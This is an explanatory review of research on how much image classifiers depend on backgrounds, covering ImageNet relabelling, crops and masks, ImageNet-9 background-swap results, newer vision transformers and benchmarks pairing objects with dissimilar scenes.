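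For each photograph, the annotators could see boxes from a detector and 20 possible labels from an image-text model, and could accept, change or ignore them. The researchers also gave several annotators the same photographs without telling them, and compared the results. In a second round, still under way when the researchers published, annotators rechecked their work with suggestions from multimodal language models, which take both images and text. On difficult photographs where GPT-4o had disagreed with them, the annotators accepted its answer or added it to their own about half the time.

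At first the annotators marked every object they could find. But some objects covered only a few dozen pixels and were recognisable only from their surroundings, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The researchers then limited the labels to objects that a person notices immediately.

About 12% of the original labels were wrong, and 3.8% of the photographs contained no object from any ImageNet class. A classifier that matches the original label on one of those photographs can't have recognised an object of that class.

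A third of the photographs needed more than one label. Sometimes a single object has two labels, such as "cardigan" and "wool", but 15,754 photographs have objects of different classes in separate boxes. When a test replaces everything outside a computer mouse's box, it may also remove a keyboard and a phone. The keyboard may have helped the classifier recognise the mouse, or it may have led it to answer "keyboard" instead, so removing the keyboard can lower or raise accuracy.

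The new boxes do not suit every background test because they include more background than the tight, separate boxes of the original set. Annotators left a moderate margin around each object and drew a single box around any group of five or more objects of the same class. The new annotations are more useful for finding and excluding photographs with wrong labels or extra objects.

### What happens when classifiers see only the box

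Volkov and colleagues also cut out every new box, producing 96,051 crops that averaged 33% of the original photograph's area. They tested conventional supervised classifiers, which learn from labelled photographs, along with image-text models and one multimodal language model, Gemma 4. The table shows top-1 accuracy for four of these models.

| Model | Type | Whole photograph | Largest box | All boxes | Widened crops |
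|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Supervised | 91.4% | 80.6% | 58.0% | 77.8% |
| EfficientNetV2-XL | Supervised | 88.3% | 79.6% | 63.7% | 76.7% |
| SigLIP2-g | Image-text | 89.0% | 82.2% | 71.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal language model | 75.4% | 69.8% | 59.7% | 65.8% |

EVA-02 lost 33.5 percentage points of accuracy when the test used all the boxes, while Gemma 4 lost 15.7. Volkov and colleagues conclude that multimodal language models are much less affected by the loss of context. That may be true, but Gemma 4 was the only such model they tested on crops, and it was less accurate than the others to begin with. EVA-02 and Gemma 4 did about equally well on the crops.

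The drop of 33.5 points is also a poor measure of reliance on background. Many crops show a minor object, such as a sock in a photograph of a fountain, that the classifier did not have to name when it saw the whole picture. Crops of small objects are also blurry once enlarged. Volkov and colleagues suggest that supervised models do badly partly because they learned from whole photographs rather than small, tight crops.

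Using only the largest box in each photograph removes most of these minor objects and shrinks EVA-02's drop to 10.8 points. The comparison still favors the whole photograph, because a prediction for it can match any of the photograph's labels, while a prediction for a crop has to match the label of that box.

The published results allow a fairer comparison of whole photographs and crops. EVA-02 scored 91.5% on whole photographs with one label. On photographs with several labels, it named the object in the largest box 58.8% of the time. The average of these scores, weighted by the number of photographs, is about 80%, almost the same as its score on the largest crops. By the same calculation, Gemma 4 scores about 66% on whole photographs and 70% on the crops. So most or all of the apparent loss comes from the stricter marking. Context may still help these models, because cropping also removes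 rival objects, and the gain from removing them may offset a real loss from removing context.

Volkov and colleagues also widened each box as far as they could without touching another box, and left out boxes that already overlapped. The 38,628 widened crops covered 82% of the photograph on average, and EVA-02's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 77.8%. The researchers attribute the improvement to the extra context. But boxes in crowded scenes are more likely to overlap, so the remaining objects were probably easier to recognise. The widened crops also needed less enlargement, which may also have helped.

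### Outlines instead of boxes

The easiest way to make a segmentation mask is to start from the bounding box. GrabCut, the algorithm Xiao and colleagues used, treats everything outside the box as background, then uses colours and edges to identify which pixels inside it belong to the object.

*Simple Does It* (2016) reports GrabCut's accuracy on PASCAL VOC 2012, a smaller collection with hand-made outlines. GrabCut's outlines had a mean overlap of 72.9% with the true ones, and an improved version reached 75.2%. A tight box that is 60% full has a 60% overlap with the object, so GrabCut may be only moderately better than the box it starts from. Its mistakes can also be worse for this purpose, because a tight box never cuts off part of the object, while GrabCut may leave out a white paw against snow.

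People draw much better outlines. The cut-outs in ImageNet-BG come from ImageNet-S. To build it, Gao, Li and colleagues had annotators mark 39,842 of the validation images, with about 400 to 500 contour points per image (*Large-scale Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation*, 2021). When four people outlined the same 100 photographs, their masks overlapped by 98.7% on average. The overlap was 93.4% for objects that cover less than 5% of the image, because the uncertain edge makes up more of a small object.

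ImageNet-S covers only 919 classes because Gao and colleagues left out those they considered impossible to outline, such as bookshops, valleys and libraries. Photographs in these classes do have bounding boxes, but the scene is the object, so it hardly makes sense to ask whether a classifier relies on the background. *Rethinking Localization Map* (2020) describes another set of hand-made masks, for 44,271 validation images. The set excludes 5,729 photographs in which it was unclear which pixels belonged to the object.

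Automatic segmentation is faster but less reliable. Fatima and colleagues gave ImageNet's boxes to Segment Anything and repeated their test with the resulting masks. ConvNeXt-Base recognised 79.8% of objects when they pasted the whole box, at 112 by 112 pixels, onto its original scene with the object removed, but 67.8% when they pasted only the object, cut out with the mask. They attribute the drop to poor masks of small and thin objects such as insects, and went back to using boxes.

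Bad masks probably don't fully explain why accuracy is lower with masks than with boxes, because a mask also removes the scenery that a box keeps. On random scenes, ConvNeXt-Base scored 67.4% with boxes and 42.9% with masks. Moving the object from its own scene to a random one lowered accuracy by 12.4 points with boxes and 24.9 with masks. A larger drop with masks would be expected if the background left inside a box makes the classifier's reliance on background look smaller than it is. But a damaged object would also make a classifier depend more on the scene, and in two of the five networks the drop was almost the same with boxes and masks.

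### What the shape of the cut reveals

Masks cause another problem in background-only tests because their shape can reveal the object they cover. For example, a hole shaped like a pair of sunglasses shows that sunglasses were there. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this by covering objects with grey or black masks that followed their outlines. They then cut each mask into four pieces and moved each piece to the opposite corner, which covered the same area but broke up the outline.

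Breaking up the mask usually uncovers part of the object, so accuracy should rise. For sunglasses and obelisks, it rose much less than with a method that stops the network from processing the covered pixels or the mask's shape, probably because the intact outline was already a strong clue. Colour may have contributed, since many sunglasses are black and many obelisks grey. In a background-only test, such an outline would make the background seem more informative than it is.

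The filling can also make the background seem less informative than it is. For example, ResNet-50 often mistook the prairie grouse for the black grouse when the mask was black.

Xiao and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. A network they trained on all the ImageNet photographs of their nine classes scored 55.8% when a black silhouette replaced the object and 34.0% when a black rectangle did. The silhouette both reveals the object's shape and leaves more of the background visible, so the 21.8-point difference combines the two effects.

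A rectangle reveals only the object's size and proportions, but Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that a network might associate a plain rectangle with a class such as "crate".

The outline is part of the object, so a test that keeps the object does not leak information by showing it. But cutting an animal out of tall grass and placing it on a plain background can make its shape clearer than in the photograph, which would reduce the drop in accuracy. A bounding box keeps the grass around the animal and adds a visible rectangle to the scene.

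Many of the same photographs have both hand-made masks and the original boxes, so researchers can run the test with each. If accuracy drops by similar amounts, the background left inside the boxes probably made little difference. If it drops much more with masks, researchers can check by eye whether the masks have damaged the objects. Where the cut-outs look intact, the box test probably understated the classifier's reliance on background.

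## How much accuracy is lost when another image replaces the background?

ImageNet-trained classifiers lost 19 to 35 percentage points of accuracy when Xiao and colleagues moved objects onto backgrounds from randomly chosen classes. Only 6 to 14 of those points were due to the mismatch between the background's class and the object's. The classifiers lost the rest even when the new background came from another photograph of the object's own class.

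### How ImageNet-9 combines objects and backgrounds

ImageNet-9 has 4,050 test photographs, 450 for each of nine labels: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. These labels cover 370 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with 116 under dog but only 16 under fish.

Xiao and colleagues cut the objects out with GrabCut, so their test keeps only what is inside the outline GrabCut finds. It removes the background in the corners of the bounding box and any part of the object that GrabCut missed. Accuracy may therefore fall further than in a test that keeps the whole box.

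Each object appears in three mixed versions. Their backgrounds come from other ImageNet-9 photographs, with the objects in those photographs tiled over. Mixed-Same uses a background from the object's own class, Mixed-Rand uses one from a random class, and Mixed-Next uses one from the next class in the list above. The background gap is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

### The accuracies

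Xiao and colleagues tested two groups of five networks. One group was trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The other was trained on only the nine broad classes, using a training set about four times as large as ImageNet-9's because it also included photographs without bounding boxes. The last two columns of the table divide each network's total drop in accuracy into two parts.

| Training | Network | Original | Same-class background | Random-class background | Drop from original to same-class | Background gap |
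|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 classes | MobileNetV3-Small | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 21.3 | 13.6 |
| 1,000 classes | EfficientNet-B0 | 95.6% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 15.9 | 11.9 |
| 1,000 classes | ResNet-50 | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 classes | Wide-ResNet-50x2 | 95.8% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 14.1 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 classes | Most accurate of the five | 96.8% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 11.4 | 7.8 |
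| Nine classes | Least accurate of the five | 86.7% | 76.2% | 54.2% | 10.5 | 22.0 |
| Nine classes | ShuffleNet | 95.7% | 86.7% | 69.4% | 9.0 | 17.3 |
| Nine classes | ResNet-50 | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 6.4 | 14.3 |
| Nine classes | Wide-ResNet-50x2 | 97.2% | 90.6% | 78.0% | 6.6 | 12.6 |
| Nine classes | Most accurate of the five | 97.6% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 6.6 | 13.0 |

The accuracy gap ranges from 6.0 to 13.6 points for the ImageNet-trained networks and from 12.6 to 22.0 for the others. Xiao and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-trained networks depend less on backgrounds.

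However, a small gap between accuracy on same-class and random-class backgrounds means only that a network gained little from a background of the right class, not that it recognised more objects on unfamiliar backgrounds. The two ResNet-50s had almost the same accuracy as each other on the original photographs, and again on random-class backgrounds, so their total drops were similar, at 19.9 and 20.7 points. The ImageNet-trained one had a smaller gap because it did worse on same-class backgrounds, scoring 82.3% to the other's 89.9%. The ImageNet-trained Wide-ResNet-50x2 did worse than its counterpart on both kinds of background.

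With only 4,050 images, sampling error could also move ResNet-50's gap by nearly 2 points in either direction, if we treat its predictions on the two test sets as independent. The true margin is probably narrower because the sets share the same objects, but a difference of a point or two between networks could still be due to chance.

### Splitting the drop

For the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, the total drop splits as follows:

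(96.2 − 82.3) + (82.3 − 76.3) = 13.9 + 6.0 = 19.9 percentage points.

The network classified about 563 fewer of the 4,050 photographs correctly when a background from the same class replaced the original, and about 243 fewer again when the new background came from a random class. These are net figures, because a new background also turns some wrong answers into right ones. About 30% of the total drop comes from changing the background's class.

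The other 70% has several possible causes. GrabCut may have cut off part of the object or left a ragged edge. The object's lighting may not match the new scene, and a patch of tiled background may show beside it. A background from the same broad class may also lack useful details from the object's original surroundings. For example, a penguin could get the background of a hummingbird photograph. If the network then fails because the ice is gone, it did rely on the background, but the loss counts towards the 13.9 points, not the 6.0.

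The background gap is therefore a cautious estimate of background reliance. For this network, that reliance could account for as little as 6 of the 19.9 points or for most of them, and the published accuracies do not narrow the range.

To measure how pasting itself affects accuracy, apart from the loss of the original scene, researchers can paste each object back into its own photograph. ImageNet-9 has no such images, but Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, ran this check on COCO photographs. Li cut out 800 animals and vehicles along their annotated outlines and blended them back over their own surroundings. For 18 of 20 ImageNet classifiers, accuracy changed by at most one percentage point. On a second set of photographs, 14 of the 20 stayed within that limit.

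So careful cutting and pasting can by itself reduce accuracy very little. Li's check would miss some problems, though, since a classifier that lost 50 correct answers and gained 50 others would pass. An object in its own photograph also matches the colours and lighting around it, which hides a seam that a new background might expose. And GrabCut's outlines are rougher than COCO's. Li's result makes it unlikely that blending alone caused the 13.9-point drop, but poor outlines, visible mismatches and the loss of the original scene remain possible causes.

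The gap itself needs a small correction, because about one random background in nine matches the object's class. If w is the accuracy on backgrounds from the other eight classes, then

76.3 = (1/9) × 82.3 + (8/9) × w,

which gives w = 75.55. With only mismatched backgrounds, ResNet-50's gap would be 6.75 points instead of 6.0.

The same correction helps explain the lower accuracy on Mixed-Next, in which every background comes from a wrong class. The ResNet-50 trained on nine classes scored 71.2% on Mixed-Next and 75.6% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 4.4 points. Removing the matching backgrounds from Mixed-Rand would lower the score on that dataset to 73.8%, which accounts for 1.8 points of the gap. The rest may depend on which classes are neighbours in the class list.

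All these figures are averages over backgrounds that weren't chosen to be difficult, but for most objects Xiao and colleagues could find a background that made a classifier fail.

### Why the two groups differ

To find out why ImageNet training led to a smaller gap, Xiao and colleagues first considered the number of classes. A lawn may help a network recognise a dog, but it is little use for telling a terrier from a spaniel, so finer classes might force a network to learn more from the object.

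To test whether finer classes reduce the gap, the researchers took 16 ImageNet classes from each of the nine groups, 144 in all. They trained networks on the same photographs with the classes kept separate, or merged in twos, fours, eights or sixteens. The network with 144 classes had a gap of 13.3 points, only 2.3 less than the network with nine, and it was less accurate on original photographs. The two ResNet-50s in the table differ by 8.3 points, so finer classes explain at most part of that difference. However, ImageNet divides these groups into 370 classes, and the experiment did not test how much that extra detail would change the gap.

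Xiao and colleagues then varied the amount of training data, from a quarter of the ImageNet-9 training set to four times its size. Accuracy rose on every test set, but the gap hardly changed, so they concluded that more data did not explain the difference either.

Other results fit this conclusion less well. A ResNet-50 trained on the 45,405 training photographs of ImageNet-9 scored 73.8% on same-class backgrounds and 53.6% on random ones, a gap of 20.2 points. The ResNet-50 trained on about four times as many photographs had a gap of 14.3 points. The experiment on data size used a lower learning rate because training on the smallest sets failed otherwise, and the lower rate may have affected the result. More data may therefore reduce the gap more than that experiment suggests.

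The remaining possibilities were that the networks need more photographs of these nine groups than ImageNet contains, or that they benefit from photographs of ImageNet's other 630 classes. Xiao and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small pixel changes designed to cause errors, but it did not reduce the gap. Training on random backgrounds almost eliminated the gap, but that can't explain the results of the ImageNet-trained networks, which learned from ordinary photographs.

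The other part of the drop also needs explaining. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 lost 13.9 points when it received a same-class background, more than twice the 6.4 points its nine-class counterpart lost. Perhaps a network that has learned to distinguish 116 kinds of dog depends on details of ears and fur that a rough outline destroys. If so, the ImageNet-trained network would be more sensitive to damaged objects as well as less dependent on the class of the background.

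### Do a third of photographs need their background?

Xiao and colleagues also report that a classifier needed the background to recognise about 35% of the test photographs. They got this figure by comparing its predictions on three versions of each photograph: the original, the Mixed-Rand version, and the background alone with the object covered by tiling. They used the Mixed-Rand prediction as a proxy for the classifier's prediction on the object by itself.

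| Original | Random-class background | Background alone | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | The classifier needs the background |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The classifier needs both object and background |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The background misleads the classifier |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Object and background together mislead it |
| Same result as with the random background | Same result as with the original | Either | The background makes no difference |

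The 35% is the sum of the first two rows. Both rows count images that the classifier got right in their original form and wrong with a random-class background, whether or not it was right on the background alone.

The figure comes from the ResNet-50 trained on the 45,405 photographs of ImageNet-9, a much weaker network than either ResNet-50 in the first table. It scored 86.0% on originals and 53.6% on random-class backgrounds, a drop of 32.4 points. That drop equals the share of photographs that went from right to wrong minus the share that went from wrong to right. If the first share is 35%, the second is about 3%. The claim about individual photographs therefore largely restates the overall drop, and it includes every cause of that drop. The network lost 12.2 points even on same-class backgrounds, where the class of the background doesn't change.

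By the same reasoning, the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 went from right to wrong on at least 19.9% of photographs. The exact share would be somewhat higher, since some answers went from wrong to right. The 35% figure therefore shouldn't be taken as a property of ImageNet classifiers in general.

Accuracy on Mixed-Rand may also be a poor measure of how well a classifier recognises the object alone, because the random background may favour another class. A classifier that mistakes a lizard for an insect because the new background shows a flower may still recognise the lizard on a plain background.

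The result for each object also depends on chance, because the test uses only one random background per object. If a classifier can recognise a certain dog on 70% of backgrounds, there is a 30% chance that the test will count the dog as one that needs its original background. Testing each object on ten or twenty backgrounds would distinguish such cases from objects that the classifier can recognise only in their original scene.

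*DECAF* (You, 2026) uses a stricter comparison, with 32 networks and 768 of the ImageNet-9 objects. A photograph counts as background reliance only if the classifier is right on Mixed-Same and then, on Mixed-Rand, either changes its answer or gives the correct class a probability at least 0.20 lower. Starting from Mixed-Same prevents most pasting damage from counting as reliance. The probability rule also detects reliance that does not change the answer, such as a fall from 0.95 to 0.70. But the result for each object still depends on a single pair of backgrounds.

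Another measure is how often a classifier tested on the Mixed-Next version switches to the class of the new background. If it labels a dog on a bird background "bird", the background clearly misled it, whereas the label "fish" might just mean the dog was badly cut out.

Of the 72 networks tested, 24 are ImageNet classifiers, which choose among 1,000 classes rather than nine, so the study adds up the probabilities within each of the nine groups. This can change the predicted group. If a network gives a probability of 0.25 to each of two dog breeds and 0.40 to a shark, its top class is a fish, but the dog group has the highest total.

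### A background swap across ImageNet's classes

Nine broad classes make an easy test, since a network that mistakes one breed of dog for another is still counted as correct. In 2026, *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* reported a background swap that keeps ImageNet's fine-grained classes. The researchers cut out objects with the hand-made ImageNet-S masks and placed each on a background chosen at random from ten scenes: forest, jungle, lake, underwater, mountain range, tundra, desert, beach, sky or city.

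The researchers wanted to test a classifier that hides part of each image before classifying it. A first network produces a mask, replaces the pixels it excludes with Gaussian noise that matches the image's average brightness and contrast, and passes the result to a ResNet-18, a small, older network. The two networks train together, and the ResNet-18 also learns from whole images so that the researchers could test it with and without the mask.

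| Classifier | Original ImageNet | Swapped backgrounds | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 70.22% | 57.23% | 12.99 |
| Mask-trained ResNet-18, whole image | 69.76% | 57.31% | 12.45 |
| Mask-trained ResNet-18, masked image | 68.02% | 59.97% | 8.05 |

The ordinary classifier lost 13 points. The test had no version with same-class backgrounds, so we can't tell how many of these points came from cutting and pasting. The loss may not split the same way as it did for ImageNet-9, because the masks are better and the classes much finer.

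The last two rows, which compare one classifier with the mask off and on, give some indirect evidence that the new backgrounds misled it. The mask lowered accuracy by 1.74 points on original photographs but raised it by 2.66 points on swapped backgrounds. The pasted objects were the same either way, so damage to them can't explain the gain. Hiding parts of the new scene evidently helped, though some of the gain may have come from hiding the seams rather than the scene's content.

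The comparison with original images is also imprecise. ImageNet-S leaves out classes such as valleys and libraries, whereas the accuracies on originals appear to cover all of ImageNet. If the missing classes are easier or harder than average, part of the 13 points comes from the different mix of photographs. Some scenes also resemble ImageNet classes such as "seashore", "lakeside" and "alp", so a classifier that labels a bird on a beach "seashore" is marked wrong even though the label correctly describes the image.

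Some studies with fine-grained classes compare pasted images with each other. Bersch and colleagues placed objects from 918 classes on backgrounds that varied in similarity to the object's class. Across 35 networks, accuracy was about 9 to 19 points lower on the most dissimilar backgrounds than on the most similar ones. Every image was a composite, so the effect of pasting largely cancels out. Bersch and colleagues warn against attributing the difference from original photographs to the background alone, because scaling and inserting the objects may have lowered accuracy even on the most similar backgrounds. On ImageNet, Nauen and colleagues also find that classifiers do worse with backgrounds from all classes than with backgrounds from the object's own class.

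These tests all cut objects out along an outline. The closest result for whole boxes comes from Fatima and colleagues, who found that ConvNeXt-Base lost 12.4 points of accuracy when they moved each box from its own scene to a random one. Their baseline is better than Mixed-Same because the object starts in its own surroundings, but the boxes were smaller than in the original photographs, which probably made the scene matter more.

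### ImageNet-9 results for newer networks

Researchers still use ImageNet-9 to test newer networks, many of them vision transformers, which divide an image into small patches and process them together. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, some of them built on DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained on images without labels. In *LeVLJEPA*, Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) tested three vision transformers trained on images and captions. They kept each one fixed and trained only a simple final layer to recognise ImageNet-9's nine broad classes. The differences in the table are calculated from unrounded accuracies where available.

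| Network | Final classes | Original | Same-class background | Random-class background | Drop from original to same-class | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 92.1% | 87.4% | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| DINOv2, base size | 1,000 | 98.1% | 93.1% | 87.1% | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| DINOv2, large | 1,000 | 98.3% | 95.5% | 90.2% | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| iFAM | 1,000 | 97.5% | 93.5% | 91.1% | 4.0 | 2.4 |
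| InfoNCE (the CLIP training method) | Nine | 96.0% | 89.4% | 77.3% | 6.6 | 12.1 |
| SigLIP | Nine | 96.4% | 89.4% | 78.4% | 7.0 | 11.1 |
| LeVLJEPA | Nine | 97.0% | 91.0% | 79.8% | 6.0 | 11.3 |

The ResNet-152 and the two DINOv2 networks lost 8 to 11 points in total, about half as many as the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 of 2020. Almost all of the improvement came from same-class backgrounds, where they lost 3 to 5 points and the ResNet-50 lost 13.9. Their background gaps of 4.7 to 6.0 points were hardly smaller than the ResNet-50's, so the smaller total drop may mainly reflect better handling of cut-out objects rather than a halving of background reliance.

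Aniraj and colleagues note that the DINOv2 networks had larger accuracy gaps than some networks trained only on ImageNet, and infer that more advanced pre-training does not by itself make a classifier robust to new backgrounds. The results support this inference, but they don't show that such pre-training does harm. The gaps differ by little more than a point, and the large DINOv2 network was more accurate than ResNet-152 on both kinds of background.

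The paper's own system, iFAM, had the smallest gap, 2.4 points. One transformer selects the image patches that seem to belong to the object, and a second receives only those patches and classifies them. Some gap remains, probably because the first transformer still receives the whole image and can select the wrong patches.

Kuhn and colleagues found gaps about twice as large, close to those of the nine-class networks from 2020. This fits the earlier pattern, in which classifiers trained on the nine broad classes gained more from a matching background. The broad classes may not be the cause, though, because these transformers were also trained on different data from the other models in the table.

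Kuhn and colleagues conclude that LeVLJEPA is less sensitive to backgrounds than the two other training methods because its accuracy fell by 17.2 points from original images to random-class backgrounds, compared with 18.1 for SigLIP and 18.7 for InfoNCE. The background gap does not support this ranking, since LeVLJEPA's gap is 0.2 points larger than SigLIP's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. LeVLJEPA's advantage over SigLIP had already appeared on same-class backgrounds, so it may have tolerated the pasting better or depended less on each object's particular scene.

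## Which replacement backgrounds and which objects cause the largest drops?

A random background may suit an object almost as well as its original one, or it may show a place where the object never appears. In November 2026, Bersch and colleagues released their 1,137 emptied scenes and library of cut-out objects as a benchmark called ImageNet-OOC1k. They ranked every pairing of scene and object by the distance between the class of the scene's original object and the class of the new one. Accuracy fell as this distance grew in all 35 classifiers they tested.

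### How the distance works

The distance comes from the last layer of a trained classifier. This layer holds a list of weights for each class. To score a class, the classifier multiplies its weights by the features found in the image and adds up the results, so classes with similar weights respond to similar features. If u_i and u_j are the weight lists of classes i and j, the distance between them is

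D(i, j) = 1 − (u_i · u_j) / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_j‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Bersch and colleagues calculated this distance for every pair of classes in ten classifiers, put the ten sets of distances on a common scale and averaged them. By this measure, the classes nearest to "hen" are other birds, and those nearest to "holster" are weapons.

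The main test used 260 of the scenes, with up to four objects from every class pasted onto each, for a total of 953,862 images. Average accuracy across the 35 classifiers was 14.5 points lower for the 25 classes furthest from a scene than for the 25 nearest to it.

A simplified calculation shows why accuracy should fall with this distance. Suppose all the weight lists have length 1, and a background shifts the image's features by k in the direction of its own class b. The score of b then rises by k. The score of the object's class o rises by k times the cosine, so b gains on o by

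k − k · (u_o · u_b) = k · D(o, b).

If k is 4 and the cosine is 0.5, the object's class gets 2 of the 4 points, so its lead shrinks by 2. If the classes are unrelated and the cosine is 0, its lead shrinks by 4. Real networks are more complicated because features of the object and the scene interact in earlier layers. The calculation predicts the direction of the effect but not its size, which depends on how strongly the background affects the features.

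### Size, placement and edges

Differences in the objects' size or placement are unlikely to have caused the drop, since these properties hardly varied with distance. Of the 18 properties Bersch and colleagues checked, the area of the object's box was estimated to contribute most to the drop, but it accounted for only about 0.4 of the 14.5 points.

They also fitted a regression for each classifier to estimate how accuracy changes with distance when other properties stay the same. Controlling for size, position and the general difficulty of each scene hardly changed the result. Also controlling for the difficulty of each cut-out reduced the average fall from 14.5 to 9.9 points, so up to a third of the original fall may come from objects that are both far from many of the scenes and hard to recognise in any scene. Accuracy still declined with distance for all 35 classifiers.

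To test the effect of visible seams, the researchers measured jumps in brightness and colour across the objects' outlines in another 30,000 images. Adding these measurements to the regression changed the typical slope only from −0.585 to −0.583 points per 100 ranks of distance.

These controls can't rule out mismatches between individual objects and scenes. A fish photographed underwater has a blue tint that suits other underwater scenes but looks wrong in a desert. Such mismatches probably become more common with distance. Bersch and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate them from the difference in class.

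### Is the result circular?

The distance was built from the weights of ten classifiers, eight of which were also among the 35 tested, so it might predict those eight classifiers' mistakes by construction. Those eight lost 15.4 points on average, but 21 classifiers from families not used to build the distance also lost an average of 13.3 points.

Bersch and colleagues then ranked the pairings by the weights of one classifier at a time. Seven of the eight classifiers lost an average of 11.4 points when their own weights were used for the ranking and 11.1 when other classifiers' weights were used, so a classifier's own weights were little better at predicting its mistakes. The exception was ResNet-101, which lost 24.3 points with its own weights and 10.9 with those of others. However, the other 34 classifiers also lost 20.5 points when ResNet-101's weights were used.

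The researchers also calculated distances between classes using DINOv1, DINOv2 and MAE, three networks trained on unlabelled images. They kept each network's features fixed and trained a new final layer to recognise ImageNet's classes. For comparison, they measured how similar the classes' photographs are in DINOv2's features, without training a final layer.

| Source of the distance | Average change in accuracy from nearest to furthest classes |
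|---|---|
| Weights of the ten classifiers | −14.5 points |
| New final layer on DINOv1 | −8.1 |
| New final layer on DINOv2 | −10.2 |
| New final layer on MAE | −12.5 |
| Similarity of photographs in DINOv2, best match | +2.2 |
| Similarity of photographs in DINOv2, average of five best matches | +2.1 |

When distance was based on the similarity of photographs, accuracy fell at medium distances and then recovered at larger ones. Accuracy also did not decline steadily with distances based on class names or on WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning.

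These results answer the objection that the classifiers merely predicted their own mistakes. They also show that accuracy declines steadily with distance only if the distance measures how an ImageNet classifier tells classes apart, so the researchers' term "semantic distance" is too broad. People's judgments of how badly an object fits a scene might give a different curve, but Bersch and colleagues have not tested this.

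### Scenes that reverse the pattern

The decline is an average over scenes. In 76 of the 260 scenes (29%), accuracy tended to rise as the object's class became more distant. The rise was strong in 25 of these scenes, while 129 scenes showed a strong decline by the same measure.

Most of the scenes with a strong decline were natural, while the reverse was more common in settings such as rooms and roads. Bersch and colleagues hypothesise that natural scenes create narrower expectations, since a table may hold almost anything but few things float in the sea. The reversal doesn't mean that settings such as rooms and roads made objects easier to recognise than a blank background would, because the comparison is between near and distant objects on the same scene.

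### When the evidence is found but lost

Some classifiers fail on a strange background even though part of the network has identified the object. Bersch and colleagues looked for such cases in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that divides each image into 196 patches. A separate class token collects information from the patches, and the final layer normally takes only this token as input. The researchers also applied the final layer to each patch to see which class it would predict.

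On a sample of 75,000 composites, ViT-B/16 classified 57.2% correctly. It misclassified 14.1% even though at least 20 patch predictions were correct. These "found-but-lost" cases make up a third of its errors. The cut-outs covered about a tenth of the image on average, or roughly 20 patches, so the 20-patch threshold is close to the typical object's area.

Patches exchange information as the network processes them, so the object's class can spread to patches that show only background. In clear successes, about 142 patches were classified as the object by the end, compared with about 54 when the network found the object but still misclassified the image. In those misclassified images, the correct class typically ranked second.

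The researchers tried swapping the first and second choices when their scores were close, their classes were far apart, and the patches classified as the second choice formed a tighter cluster. This corrected 4,705 wrong answers and made 456 right answers wrong, a net gain of 5.7 points. They had set the thresholds on the same images, which probably inflated the gain. With the same thresholds, four other transformers gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points. One of those four averages its patches and has no class token, yet 14.9% of its answers were found-but-lost, so the token cannot be the only cause.

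Accuracy fell as objects and backgrounds became more dissimilar, but lost evidence explains little of this decline. In most of the additional errors, few or no patches were classified as the object.

### The worst background for each object

A tester can also search for a background that makes the classifier fail on a given object. Xiao and colleagues did this with ImageNet-9 in 2020 and, for 87.5% of the objects, found at least one background that made a classifier answer with the background's class.

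This figure measures how often a search finds at least one background that fools the classifier, which is very different from typical accuracy. Each ImageNet-9 object has 3,600 test backgrounds from the eight other classes. If each background had an independent 0.06% chance of fooling the classifier, searching all 3,600 would succeed for about 88% of objects.

Some backgrounds fool a classifier much more often than others. The most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes classify 52% of the objects from other classes as insects. Trying every insect background raised this to 66.6%, only about 15 points more. A few strong backgrounds therefore caused most of the errors, and a tester could find them without searching separately for every object. The figures may be lower for ImageNet-trained classifiers, which had smaller background gaps.

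Two classifiers can also have the same worst-case accuracy but respond to backgrounds differently. Liao and Chen (2025), in *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*, trained 250 classifiers on ImageNet-9 and tested them on each photograph with 32 new backgrounds. To choose the backgrounds, a program listed things in the original scene, such as sky and trees, and added things that often appear with them. The link from one thing to another is the share of photographs showing the first that also show the second, so if 80 of 200 photographs with sky also show a tree, the link from sky to tree is 0.4. By following these links, the program finds backgrounds that range from close matches for the original scene to more remote ones.

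Liao and Chen then plotted how each classifier's outputs varied with the distance between the original and altered images. Four classifiers with the same average accuracy and the same worst-case accuracy produced clearly different plots. Three annotators judged that two of the classifiers failed the test, one was borderline and one passed.

The annotators' agreement score, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.65 when the backgrounds came from this method and 0.38 when they were random. Agreement does not show that the judgments were correct, though, and the experiment did not test whether the classifiers that failed do worse on real photographs in unusual settings.

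### Do hard backgrounds carry over to other classifiers?

A background found by searching against one classifier may be hard only for that classifier. If each classifier is tested on its own worst backgrounds, their scores are not comparable. In a November 2026 paper, Li instead fixed one hard background type for each type of object and tested whether it was also hard for classifiers not used to choose it.

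Li used eight types of object and eight types of background from COCO. A pairing gives each type of object a different background, so there are 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 40,320 possible pairings. Li split 40 ImageNet classifiers into two groups of similar accuracy and used one group to find the pairing with the lowest average accuracy. Li then tested the other group on this pairing and on 200 random ones. All the pairings used the same objects and backgrounds, so damage from cutting and pasting should largely cancel out when comparing them.

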